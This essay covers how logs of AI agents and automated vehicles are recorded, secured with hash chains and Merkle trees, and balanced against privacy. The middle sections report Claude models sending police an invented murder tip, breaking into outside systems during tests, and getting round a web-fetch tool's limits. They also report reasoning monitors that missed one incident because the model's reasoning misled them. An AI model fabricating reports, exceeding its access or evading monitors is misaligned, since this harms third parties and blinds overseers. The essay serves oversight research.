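OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for many of these facts so that different companies' tools can read the same records. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* describe what to store in a *span*, the record of a single operation such as creating or running an agent. The span for running an agent includes the agent's identity, its version and a conversation identifier, where these are available. It should also include settings and the amount of input and output text.

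The conventions have separate fields for the model the software requested and the model that produced the response, because a request for "gpt-4" may go to "gpt-4-0613". According to the conventions, the recorded provider may also differ from the real one, since several companies accept requests in OpenAI's format.

Links between logs matter when agents work for different companies. TrueFoundry, a company that sells software for running AI systems, describes conventions for passing identifying information between an agent and the server that provides its tools. Suppose the lender's agent had asked a credit agency's agent for the missing figure, and that agent had estimated 60% from the applicant's postcode. The lender's log would contain the figure, but only the agency's log would show that it was estimated. A shared identifier would let an investigator match the two entries.

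OpenTelemetry's conventions make it optional to record the agent's instructions and the messages it receives. A lender that accepts the default and leaves them out might know which model ran and for how long, but not what anyone told it to do. Omitting the text protects privacy and saves space, but the text is among the most useful evidence about a refused loan. The fields for recording an agent's creation don't include its permissions or anyone's approval, so the lender would have to add fields for both. The human-oversight triggers in the ISO/IEC draft could prompt a record of each approval.

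The conventions are also still changing. OpenTelemetry gives them the status "Development" and has moved them to their own repository (*Moved*). Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that one update renamed the field for the provider. A lender that installed that update halfway through the year would have the provider recorded under two field names, and an auditor who searched for only one would miss half the records. Storing the version of the conventions with each record would prevent this.

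### Why a rerun can give a different answer

The log should include the agent's output, even if the lender has kept the instructions, the inputs and the name of the model, because rerunning a language model doesn't reliably reproduce its output. Rerunning does work for the formula, which always turns 30, 1 and 60 into 530.

A language model gives every possible next word, or piece of a word, a score *z*. The software turns the scores into probabilities:

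pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

*T* is a setting called the temperature, and the sum runs over all the possible words. Suppose the only two candidates are "refuse", with a score of 2.0, and "refer" (to a colleague), with a score of 1.5. The probability of "refuse" is 62% at a temperature of 1 and 73% at 0.5. The software then picks a word at random according to these probabilities, so the same application can lead to a refusal in one run and a referral in the next.

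A rerun is unlikely to reproduce a longer text exactly. If a reply contains 20 points where the model chose a word with a 90% probability, a rerun would make the same choice at all 20 only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

Engineers can reduce this randomness. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the word with the highest score. A *seed*, a number that starts the random choices from the same point, can make those choices repeat. But OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed as only "more likely" to return the same result.

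A model can produce different text from the same input partly because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A model calculates its score for a word with a huge number of additions, and their order can depend on how many other customers' requests the chip is processing at the same time. If two words are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and then the rest of the text may change too.

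The surroundings also change. The supplier may have replaced or withdrawn the model. The credit file may now include the missing utilisation figure, so an agent that requested the file again would not encounter the gap that caused the problem.

The log therefore has to contain the agent's output and every tool result, word for word. The lender can still rerun the stored application to test whether the agent is consistent, but this won't establish what the agent did on 3 March. If the agent refuses the application in 70 of 100 runs, for example, the lender learns only that it is inconsistent on this case.

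### Everything, or selected events?

Logging everything for the scoring rule takes little storage. If a full record, including the letter, is 2,000 bytes, a million applications need two gigabytes, which fit on a memory stick. The serious objection to keeping every record is the applicants' privacy.

Machines with cameras produce far more data. A sample image in the ethical black box draft takes up 307,200 bytes, so one image every ten seconds adds up to about 111 megabytes an hour. A self-driving car has several cameras, each taking many images a second, so regulators and carmakers have to choose what to keep.

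A system can record continuously in temporary memory and save the data only when something happens. UN Regulation 160, on crash recorders, defines the first step as buffering data and updating it at regular intervals. When a trigger such as a crash occurs, the recorder can save what happened just before it. Under Regulation 157, a car need not store the start and end of an ordinary lane change unless an event such as a collision or an emergency manoeuvre follows within 30 seconds.

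The newest rules for cars combine a list of events with detailed recording around triggers. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Vehicles must carry a system that stores safety data for oversight (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). An April correction to the draft made camera images mandatory from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after it (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). If the car detected that it had hit Molly, those images could help an investigator see what was in front of the car.

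UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, while The Straits Times gives January 2027. January seems more likely for the UN regulation, because Regulation 157 also dates from a 24 June and took effect the following January.

Recording around triggers works only if the triggers are well chosen. Chen and Hynd note that conventional crash recorders typically save data only in crashes severe enough to set off the airbags, so they may save nothing when a car hits a pedestrian or a cyclist. A trigger can also be too sensitive. In May 2026 the industry associations OICA and CLEPA objected to saving detailed data whenever a heavy vehicle brakes suddenly, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers have an interest in recording less, but the objection is reasonable, because a lorry's recorder that fills up with hard stops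 at traffic lights may overwrite the data from a real accident.

An agent's log can grow quickly even though it is mostly text, because the model usually receives the whole conversation again at each step. If each of 50 steps adds 1,000 words and the log stores the full input every time, it ends up with 1,275,000 words, although the conversation contains only 50,000. The software can avoid this by storing each message once and listing which messages the model received at each step.

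Long logs are also hard to search. According to Greptime, each message used to be a separate event under OpenTelemetry's conventions, so long conversations produced many entries that were "painful to query and correlate". The conventions now group the messages together.

Companies often reduce the volume by *sampling*, or keeping only some of the records. OpenTelemetry lists facts that software should have at the start of an operation to help it decide what to keep, such as the type of operation and the model requested. The software can't predict from these facts that an agent will later invent a figure. If the lender keeps records of a random tenth of its agent's runs, there is a 90% chance that it has no record of the applicant's run when she complains.

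Triggers would not have saved her record either, because the credit file arrived without an error message, the calculator worked, and the letter went out as usual. The first sign of trouble would be her complaint, perhaps weeks later. A lender should therefore keep the full record of every run that leads to a decision about a person, and use sampling only for work such as answering general questions about opening hours.

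## Can an investigator rely on the log afterwards?

Even if the lender decides to keep the full record of every refused loan, an investigator may be unable to use it two years later. A log can fail her in four ways:

- The system never recorded the event. For example, the lender's agent may have taken a figure from a document that its software doesn't log.
- Somebody altered or deleted the record, perhaps after a customer complained.
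- The company that holds the record doesn't hand it over, because it refuses, can't find it or believes it never had it.
- Nobody reads the record, so a mistake that is obvious from the log goes unnoticed for months.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case of missing records at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A setting meant only for internal use stopped Anthropic's filters for conversations about biological weapons from blocking anything, and also stopped the software from logging flagged conversations. Until April 2026, the setting applied to about 50,000 people who were giving feedback on the models and who produced around 133 million exchanges. The raw transcripts still existed, but anyone looking for the worrying conversations had to search all of them.

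### Five years without the crash data

The lawsuit *Benavides v. Tesla* involved a good record that investigators couldn't get. On the evening of 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S hit Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, as they stood beside their parked vehicle at the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida. The crash killed her and severely injured him. The driver, George McGee, said he was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, and had looked away to pick up his phone.

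Within about three minutes, the car packed its camera video, crash-recorder data and internal messages into one file and uploaded it to Tesla, according to Electrek (2025), a news site that is very critical of how Tesla behaved afterwards. Tesla calls such a file a "collision snapshot". Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, report that Tesla's servers automatically confirmed receipt and that the car then "unlinked" its own copy. Unlinking marks a file for deletion, but the contents typically stay in storage until the computer reuses the space.

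It is less clear what happened to the copy on Tesla's servers. A manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" it. Tesla later said in court that it had possessed the data all along. These accounts are hard to reconcile, but either way, the police and the family did not have the file for years.

The police nearly got the snapshot about two months after the crash, when the lead investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician there copied some data onto a thumb drive and told him that it was corrupted. The technician later stated that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it, and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified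 for the plaintiffs, explained that switching on the computer starts automatic processes, which can include a software update, and that any of them could have damaged the snapshot.

By 2024 the plaintiffs were preparing to go to trial without the snapshot. In a last attempt to recover it, they retrieved the two computers from the Florida Highway Patrol and hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years recovering data from Autopilot computers. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held, but he strongly objected. After long negotiations, he worked instead from a forensic copy, an exact duplicate of the computer's storage. Within minutes he found the key data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Electrek credits the forensic work to Moore, who presented evidence in court, whereas the hacker did not testify.

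The plaintiffs were lucky that the police had kept the parts for five years and that nothing had overwritten the file. The hacker says that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he would not be able to extract the data after a similar crash today.

The recovered data didn't settle who was to blame. The car had detected a vehicle about 52 metres ahead and a pedestrian about 35 metres ahead, but still planned a path through the place where the couple stood. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending. Tesla argued that he would have had time to react if he had been watching. Both arguments can be right. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company, according to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025).

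Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggests that the punitive damages may be even more significant than the finding of a defect, and notes the claims at trial that Tesla had deleted data. The verdict doesn't show how much weight the jury gave those claims. Judge Beth Bloom did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla had withheld the snapshot intentionally, but she ordered the company to pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering it. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy". Later that August, Tesla asked her to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, calling the data dispute an "irrelevant issue". It also planned to appeal.

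If Bloom was right, a company can keep a crucial record from investigators for five years without meaning to, so a rule that punishes only deliberate concealment would not cover cases like this one.

### Two unread records of a false police tip

In another case, two organisations held a record of the same event and neither looked at it. At about 11:30 pm on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved murder, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, which mentioned seeing someone "matching the description". The page contained no description, so anyone who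 compared it with the message could have spotted the invention.

Anthropic's test logs contained the run. The police website had also recorded the tip, but marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic found the run on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, two days before it published a report. The police called the delay "unacceptable", and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) says they criticised the company for taking two months to report the tip.

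Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and nine more to report it. Reporting deadlines mostly limit the second delay. California's 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, for example, starts when the company discovers the incident. Even if that law covered a false tip, Anthropic could have met the deadline without reading its logs any sooner.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts them into four groups: running commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, reaching restricted data, and getting round limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved government websites, and Anthropic notified each agency. It judged the real-world impact minimal. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses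 in their systems. This is a reasonable precaution, but outsiders have to take most of the report on trust. The murder tip is an exception because the police found it in their own records.

A month earlier, Anthropic's assessment of four more serious incidents had described how the company searches old records. In those incidents, Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. For the first search, an AI agent looked through about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents, but the search missed a set of transcripts it should have included. Staff noticed them in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and this led them to the fourth incident, which dated from January.

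Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first flagged those with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which came to 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Even in a search this large, the result depends on what investigators look for. Anthropic was looking for serious attacks on computer systems, and sending a false statement through an ordinary form is not such an attack. The company published its results on 9 September, 19 days before it found the murder tip.

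A reader can also misinterpret a complete transcript. In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on Claude's stated beliefs. The September assessment tested this explanation on the incident that worried Anthropic most, which involved Claude Mythos 5. Staff restarted the model from points in the stored transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

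Software that reads logs can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested monitors that examine a model's reasoning text afterwards and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. An investigator should therefore rely first on the recorded actions and results, and treat the model's comments on them as claims to test. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

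### How a hash chain exposes a change

An investigator who does get the log needs to know whether anyone has changed it. A *hash function* is a calculation that turns a record of any length into a short *fingerprint*. The same record always produces the same fingerprint, and changing one character changes the fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256-bit fingerprints, and nobody has found a practical way to make two different records with the same fingerprint.

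In a *hash chain*, the software calculates each fingerprint from the current record and the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here *r* is a record, *h* is its fingerprint and *H* is the hash function. In a toy version that can be checked by hand, *H* multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the applicant's score, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The chain starts from 0, so the refused applicant's score of 530 gives a fingerprint of 45. The next applicant scored 612. Since 7 × 45 + 612 = 927, and dividing 927 by 97 leaves a remainder of 54, the next fingerprint is 54.

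Suppose the third person scored 560, which is a pass, but the lender refused him by mistake. When he complains, an employee changes his score to 545 to make the refusal look correct.

| Record | Original score | Original fingerprint | Score after the change | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 530 | 45 | 530 | 45 |
| 2 | 612 | 54 | 612 | 54 |
| 3 | 560 | 65 | 545 | 50 |
| 4 | 575 | 60 | 575 | 52 |
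| 5 | 590 | 40 | 590 | 81 |

If the employee changes only the score, record 3 still has the fingerprint 65, but an auditor who redoes the calculation gets 50. If the employee also replaces the 65 with 50, record 3 passes the check, but the auditor now gets 52 for record 4 instead of the stored 60. The employee can hide the change only by recalculating every fingerprint from record 3 to the end of the log.

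A computer can do that almost instantly, even for a long log. The altered chain is then consistent, so nobody can detect the change from the log alone. Someone else must therefore hold a copy of the latest fingerprint. If the lender sent the original fingerprint, 40, to a regulator at the time, the regulator can compare it with the new one, 81, and see that something has changed. Comparing this one number checks all five records, because each of them affects the last fingerprint.

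Someone the lender can't instruct, and who has no stake in the outcome, should hold the copy. The software firm would be a poor choice, since its own rule might be at fault. The lender also has to send the copy before anyone has a reason to cheat. If it sends a fingerprint every midnight, an employee can still alter the day's records until then. Daily copies also help the auditor locate a change. If Monday's fingerprint still matches and Tuesday's doesn't, the auditor can concentrate on the records written in between.

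The toy function is too weak for real use. A score of 463 leaves the same remainder as 560, because they differ by 97, so the employee could have entered 463 without changing any fingerprint. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints instead of 97. A real system would also calculate the fingerprint from the whole record, including the letter and the officer's actions, rather than just the score.

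### Checking one record in a million

A hash chain is inconvenient for checking a single record. If the applicant's record is followed by a million others, she has to work through all of them to reach the fingerprint the regulator holds. She would need a million other people's records to do this, and the lender should not give her those.

A *Merkle tree*, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, arranges the fingerprints in pairs instead. With eight records, A to H, the software proceeds as follows:

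1. It calculates a fingerprint for each record.
2. It joins neighbouring fingerprints and calculates a new one for each pair: AB, CD, EF and GH.
3. It does the same with those four, which gives ABCD and EFGH.
4. It joins the last two into a single fingerprint, called the root, and sends this to the regulator.

If the applicant's record is C, the lender gives her the record and three fingerprints: D, AB and EFGH. She calculates the fingerprint of C and joins it with D to get CD. She joins that with AB to get ABCD, and then with EFGH to get the root. If her result matches the regulator's copy, the lender had exactly this record in its log when it sent the root.

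She needs three fingerprints because eight records form three levels of pairs (2³ = 8). Doubling the log adds one more, so she needs 20 for a million records (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). With SHA-256, those take up 640 bytes.

The applicant must get the root from the regulator, not the lender, because a dishonest lender could build a second tree around an altered record and give her a root that matches it. Web browsers already rely on public logs that use Merkle trees to record the certificates websites use to prove their identity.

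### What the fingerprints cannot prove

A fingerprint can't show that a record was true. The lender's agent entered a utilisation of 60% although that field was blank in the credit file. If the software had logged the 60% and sent a fingerprint to the regulator a second later, the chain would prove only that nobody had changed the invented figure since. The same applies when an officer clicks "reviewed" without opening the file.

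A hash chain also can't prove that the log is complete. A lender could score some applicants on a second copy of the software with logging switched off. The log's hash chain would have no gap, because those records never entered it. Numbering the records doesn't help if the software assigns each number as it writes the record. An auditor has to compare the log with something outside it. If the lender's website received 1,000 applications in a week and the log contains 997 scores, the other three applications need an explanation.

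A matching fingerprint is also weak evidence of when something happened. It shows that a record existed by the time the regulator received the fingerprint, but the lender could have written the record hours earlier or given it a false time. If someone destroys the log, the regulator can't recover it from the fingerprint.

In the Tesla case, if the car had sent the police a fingerprint of its snapshot within three minutes of the crash, they could have proved that the file existed and later checked whether any file Tesla produced was the original. That would have shortened the argument over whether there was any data, but the police would still have needed the file itself to see what the car had detected.

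### Custody, access and regular reading

The most direct way to protect a record is to give a full copy to someone else. Independent custody would probably have spared the Benavides family most of their search, because the police could have asked the custodian for the snapshot in 2019. It is also the most expensive remedy, because a custodian of every crash video or loan file needs secure storage and permanent funding, and it creates another place from which personal data can leak. As a compromise, the custodian could store encrypted copies while a court or regulator keeps the key. For ordinary loans, it seems enough for the lender to keep the records, send out fingerprints, and give a custodian full copies only in disputed cases.

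Access rights expose less data because the company keeps it until someone has a reason to ask. Omeiza and colleagues note that the US National Transportation Safety Board has called for automated vehicles to record events so that accidents can be investigated properly. In the EU, Article 21 of the AI Act lets a competent authority demand a high-risk system's automatic logs from the provider, as far as the provider controls them. The refused applicant has no right to the whole log, but under the GDPR she can ask for the personal data in her own record.

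But a right of access achieves little if the company replies that it has no record, as Tesla did. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive gives people injured by defective products a stronger remedy. It applies to products, including software, that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the company can try to rebut this. The injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone hid the evidence on purpose, the point on which Bloom ruled for Tesla. The directive covers harms such as injury and damaged property, so it wouldn't help someone who was only refused a loan.

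Such a presumption is hard on a company that lost its data innocently. It might also tempt companies to record less, since a court can't order them to disclose something they never had. The UN limits this temptation for cars with automated lane-keeping by listing events they must record. Lenders are freer to record less, because Article 12 doesn't specify which fields credit-scoring systems must log.

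Neither custody nor access would have revealed the false murder tip any sooner, because nobody knew there was anything to ask for. Somebody has to read logs before a complaint arrives, and for common faults a modest random sample is enough. If a share *p* of the records contain a fault, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of *n* is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the lender's letters misstate the score, an auditor who reads 300 random records has a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the errors. The auditor, not the lender, should choose the records, and only after the regulator has received the root of the Merkle tree. The lender then can't alter the chosen records undetected, because it must supply each one with about 20 fingerprints that, combined with the record's own, reproduce the regulator's root.

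Random samples are nearly useless for finding rare events. If there is one false police tip among a million test runs, a sample of 300 has a 0.03% chance of including it. A company is more likely to find such events if it picks out every record of a risky kind, such as every run in which a model submits a form to a real website, and checks them within days. Anthropic's two-stage search took a similar approach on a much larger scale, but only after the damage had occurred. METR's role suggests that outsiders should also take part. METR has access to Anthropic's transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and to staff who may share confidential information. Preparations for its investigation had already uncovered transcripts that Anthropic's own search missed.

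## How can logs be kept without exposing the people in them?

Every extra person who reads a log may catch a fault but also learns something about the people in it. This conflict is hard to avoid because the fields that let an auditor reconstruct a decision are often the ones that identify someone or reveal a private conversation.

People can still be identified from a log that leaves out their names. Suppose the lender logs only income in thousands of euros, the number of missed payments, utilisation in per cent and the loan requested in hundreds of euros. With 100 possible incomes, 6 possible numbers of missed payments, 101 levels of utilisation and 100 loan sizes, there are 6,060,000 combinations. If 100,000 people apply in a year, many of them will have a combination that no other applicant has. A former partner who knows what the refused applicant earns and how much she wanted to borrow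 could probably find her entry.

The lender could instead record each value as a broad band, with ten bands for income, three for missed payments, five for utilisation and five for loan size. That leaves 750 combinations, with an average of 133 applicants in each. The refused applicant's entry would show an income of 30,000 to 39,000 euros, one missed payment and a utilisation of 41% to 60%. Her score could be anything from 530 to 558. Since the pass mark is 550, an auditor could no longer tell whether the lender was right to refuse her.

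### Six months at least, and no longer than necessary

The GDPR's data minimisation rule limits personal data to what the purpose requires. A company may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires, though the GDPR doesn't set a fixed period. Article 17 also lets people demand erasure in some circumstances.

The AI Act requires providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26(6)) to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If the lender runs the scoring software on its own computers, this duty falls on the lender, because the software firm has no logs to keep. Banks and other institutions with governance duties under EU financial law keep the logs as part of the documents that law already requires, so they may have to keep them longer.

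For the first six months, the two laws are mostly compatible. A legal duty to keep the log is a valid reason for holding it under the GDPR, and Article 17 doesn't require a company to erase what EU law obliges it to keep. After six months, the lender needs another reason to keep the log, such as a possible legal claim.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies "unless provided otherwise" in other EU or national law, particularly data protection law. This exception seems best read as applying only where another law sets a different period, which the GDPR does not. It could also be read as applying whenever the GDPR's general principles make six months too long for a particular log field, so that a lender would have to delete the text of a chat after, say, one month, but that reading would leave little of the minimum. Even on the narrower reading, the minimum covers only what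 Article 12 requires the lender to log, and that article lists no fields for credit scoring. A lender that also recorded applicants' browsing histories could not justify this by citing the minimum.

In 2021, France's data protection authority, CNIL, recommended keeping logs of who read or changed personal data for six months to a year, and for longer only with a specific justification. The AI Act's minimum is at the bottom of that range. However, CNIL was writing mainly about security logs, which record what staff do. An applicant can also use the record of a refused loan to challenge the refusal, which can take much longer than a year. CK, the Austrian woman refused a phone contract, was still in dispute more than five years after she first won in court.

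If the applicant learns in October 2028 that her bank reported the missed payment by mistake, a lender that deletes everything after six months will have erased her record of 3 March about a month earlier. The lender would do better to keep refusals until the time limit for a legal claim has passed, and to keep only a smaller, pseudonymised set of approvals for comparison. This is compatible with the draft of ISO/IEC 24970, which, according to VDE, reserves long-term storage for logs that a company needs for legal or regulatory purposes.

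### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training ChatGPT on its articles without permission, and other publishers followed. They wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced or used their work. Most of those logs concern people who have nothing to do with the case.

In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence, refused to make OpenAI keep every log, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world, and by May it had not said whether it would set those chats aside without a court order. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May directed OpenAI to preserve and separate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

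OpenAI normally deletes such content after 30 days, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The order covered users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as companies using the models through OpenAI's programming interface, unless OpenAI had agreed to store none of their data. If one of these users deleted a chat about an illness, OpenAI had to keep it for a lawsuit between other parties. The order was also legally awkward in Europe, because the GDPR's exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU or national law. An American order doesn't fit that exception, although the separate one for legal claims might apply.

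In October 2025, the publishers and OpenAI agreed to end OpenAI's duty to preserve deleted chats (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*, 2025). OpenAI no longer had to keep chats that users deleted from 26 September onward, except those from certain agreed accounts, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). It still had to keep what it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The data that the Times still wanted kept was from April to September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025).

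By then the parties were arguing about a sample of ordinary chats. According to the objection OpenAI (2025) filed on 24 November, the publishers had first proposed 1.4 billion conversations and then 120 million, before agreeing to 20 million. The publishers estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were likely to be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 in 20 million. A sample of 100,000 would contain between one and six, too few for a reliable estimate.

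OpenAI wanted to search the sample for conversations related to the publishers' articles and hand over only those. It argued that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations were unrelated to the publishers' claims, and that removing names would not prevent users from being identified. In 2006 the internet company AOL released the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters identified one of them. OpenAI also cited an appeal court's decision that a financial regulator had no right to irrelevant wiretapped calls.

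According to Gizmodo, the Times replied that "no ChatGPT user's privacy is at risk", because OpenAI itself would anonymise the chats. In November Wang sided with the publishers in another *Order*. She found that OpenAI had not explained why its "exhaustive de-identification", combined with a court order restricting use of the material, was inadequate. She also pointed to a music-copyright case in which Anthropic had to produce an entire sample of 5 million records. The commentary *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* calls both safeguards "nonsense", since researchers have often traced supposedly anonymous data back to individuals.

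District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. He found that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). An analysis on Mondaq, which carries law firms' articles, says he distinguished ChatGPT users, who had submitted their chats voluntarily, from people whose calls the government had wiretapped. Stein could overturn Wang's orders only if they were clearly wrong or contrary to law, so his ruling doesn't show that he would have struck the same balance himself. The authors suing OpenAI also received the right to the logs.

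The publishers also objected to the chats they received. They alleged that OpenAI had hashed the conversation identifiers and made billions of redactions, which hid the names of news outlets and reporters, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*, a summary of other reports. Hiding names is usually a sensible way to protect people, but in a case about copied journalism, the names of newspapers and reporters are part of the evidence. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, dating from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

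On 9 July the Times and 16 other media organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for withholding evidence. They relied on an OpenAI employee's testimony, much of which remains secret (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI*, 2026). *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports their claim that the testimony shows OpenAI had already collected about 78 million de-identified chats before the Times sued. If that is right, OpenAI's warnings about the difficulty of preparing 20 million chats look much weaker. OpenAI has denied wrongdoing in the case generally.

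*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in early November 2026 the court had still not decided whether training on the articles was fair use. The 2026 entries that Rijo lists from OpenAI's page on the case include no ruling on the July motion, but OpenAI has little reason to publicize a ruling against it.

Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, told Bloomberg Law that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect all this data (*OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*). He is right that nobody can demand chats that a company never stored, but without stored chats, the publishers could not have tested how ChatGPT treated their work, and OpenAI could not have disproved their claims. A better compromise would have let a neutral expert search all 20 million chats on a secure computer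 and give both sides only the relevant ones. The publishers would not have had to trust OpenAI's search terms, and far fewer people would have read the other chats.

### What each remedy costs an auditor

Companies can reduce the exposure in several ways, but each one makes some question harder to answer.

| Remedy | What it protects | Question it can leave unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Recording fewer events | People whose cases cause no entry | Did anything go wrong in cases that looked normal? |
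| Deleting content before metadata | What people wrote or said | Where did the lender's agent get a utilisation of 60%? |
| Pseudonymisation | Identities, from readers without the key | Did the letter go to the right person? |
| Split access | Most records, from any one reader | Do many records share a fault that no single record reveals? |
| Storage on the device | People's data, from a leak or search of a central store | Did the same fault occur in other cars or robots? |
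| Keeping only aggregate results | Individual conversations | Why did this applicant get this decision? |

*Metadata* is information about a record, such as its time and length, rather than its content. The lender might delete its agent's conversations and search results after six months but keep the time, version and outcome for three years. It could then still count how many people each version refused. But metadata can also be revealing. If someone used a debt charity's chatbot at three in the morning on twelve nights, a person with access to the metadata could guess that she is in trouble without reading the chats.

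Metadata is also a poor substitute for content when an auditor has to find something. OpenAI said in its November objection that it compresses old chats for storage and can then search them only by a few items, such as the date. To find every chat that mentions the Times, it would have to decompress billions of them. The publishers complained that this made the logs "functionally unavailable", according to MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI*. Compression gave users little protection, since OpenAI could still read any chat it decompressed, but it made legitimate searches much harder.

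### Replacing the customer's number

Suppose the lender adds a nine-digit customer number to the full record of the refused loan so it can find all of her applications. An engineer suggests replacing the number with its SHA-256 fingerprint, which seems safe because nobody can calculate backwards from it to the number.

Replacing a nine-digit ID number in a log with a hash, a fingerprint calculated from the number, doesn't hide it, because there are only a billion nine-digit numbers. A computer that calculates 10 million hashes a second can try them all in 100 seconds and see which one matches. The same method works for dates of birth, phone numbers and anything else with few possible values.

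A *keyed hash* adds a secret to the calculation:

pseudonym = H(key, customer number)

Here *H* is a hash function designed for use with a key, such as HMAC-SHA-256. If the key is a random 256-bit number, a thief who has only the log can't usefully try the billion customer numbers, because he would also have to guess the key from about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Anyone who obtains the key can try all billion numbers, so the lender has to store the key away from the log and its readers.

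The same customer always gets the same pseudonym, which lets an auditor see that she applied three times and got three different scores. It also lets a snooper build a profile of her, as the reporters did with AOL's searches. If the lender changes the key every January, neither can link one year's records to the next.

A pseudonym doesn't protect the applicant if another field contains a letter with her name and address. The lender can store the letter with a placeholder instead of her name, and an auditor can still compare the reasons in it with the calculation. Her case number can also expose her, because anyone who finds the letter can use the number to find the record.

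Under the GDPR, pseudonymised data remains personal data for the lender, which can use the key to identify people. In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that the same data may not be personal for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. An outside auditor without the key might therefore have fewer duties than the lender. But because the loan log is so detailed, the auditor would first have to rule out that people could be identified from the income, the dates and the loan size.

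### Destroying the key

Deleting a record causes a problem in a log protected by a hash chain, because each record's fingerprint depends on all the earlier records. If the lender deletes the applicant's record, an auditor can't recompute the fingerprints from that point on.

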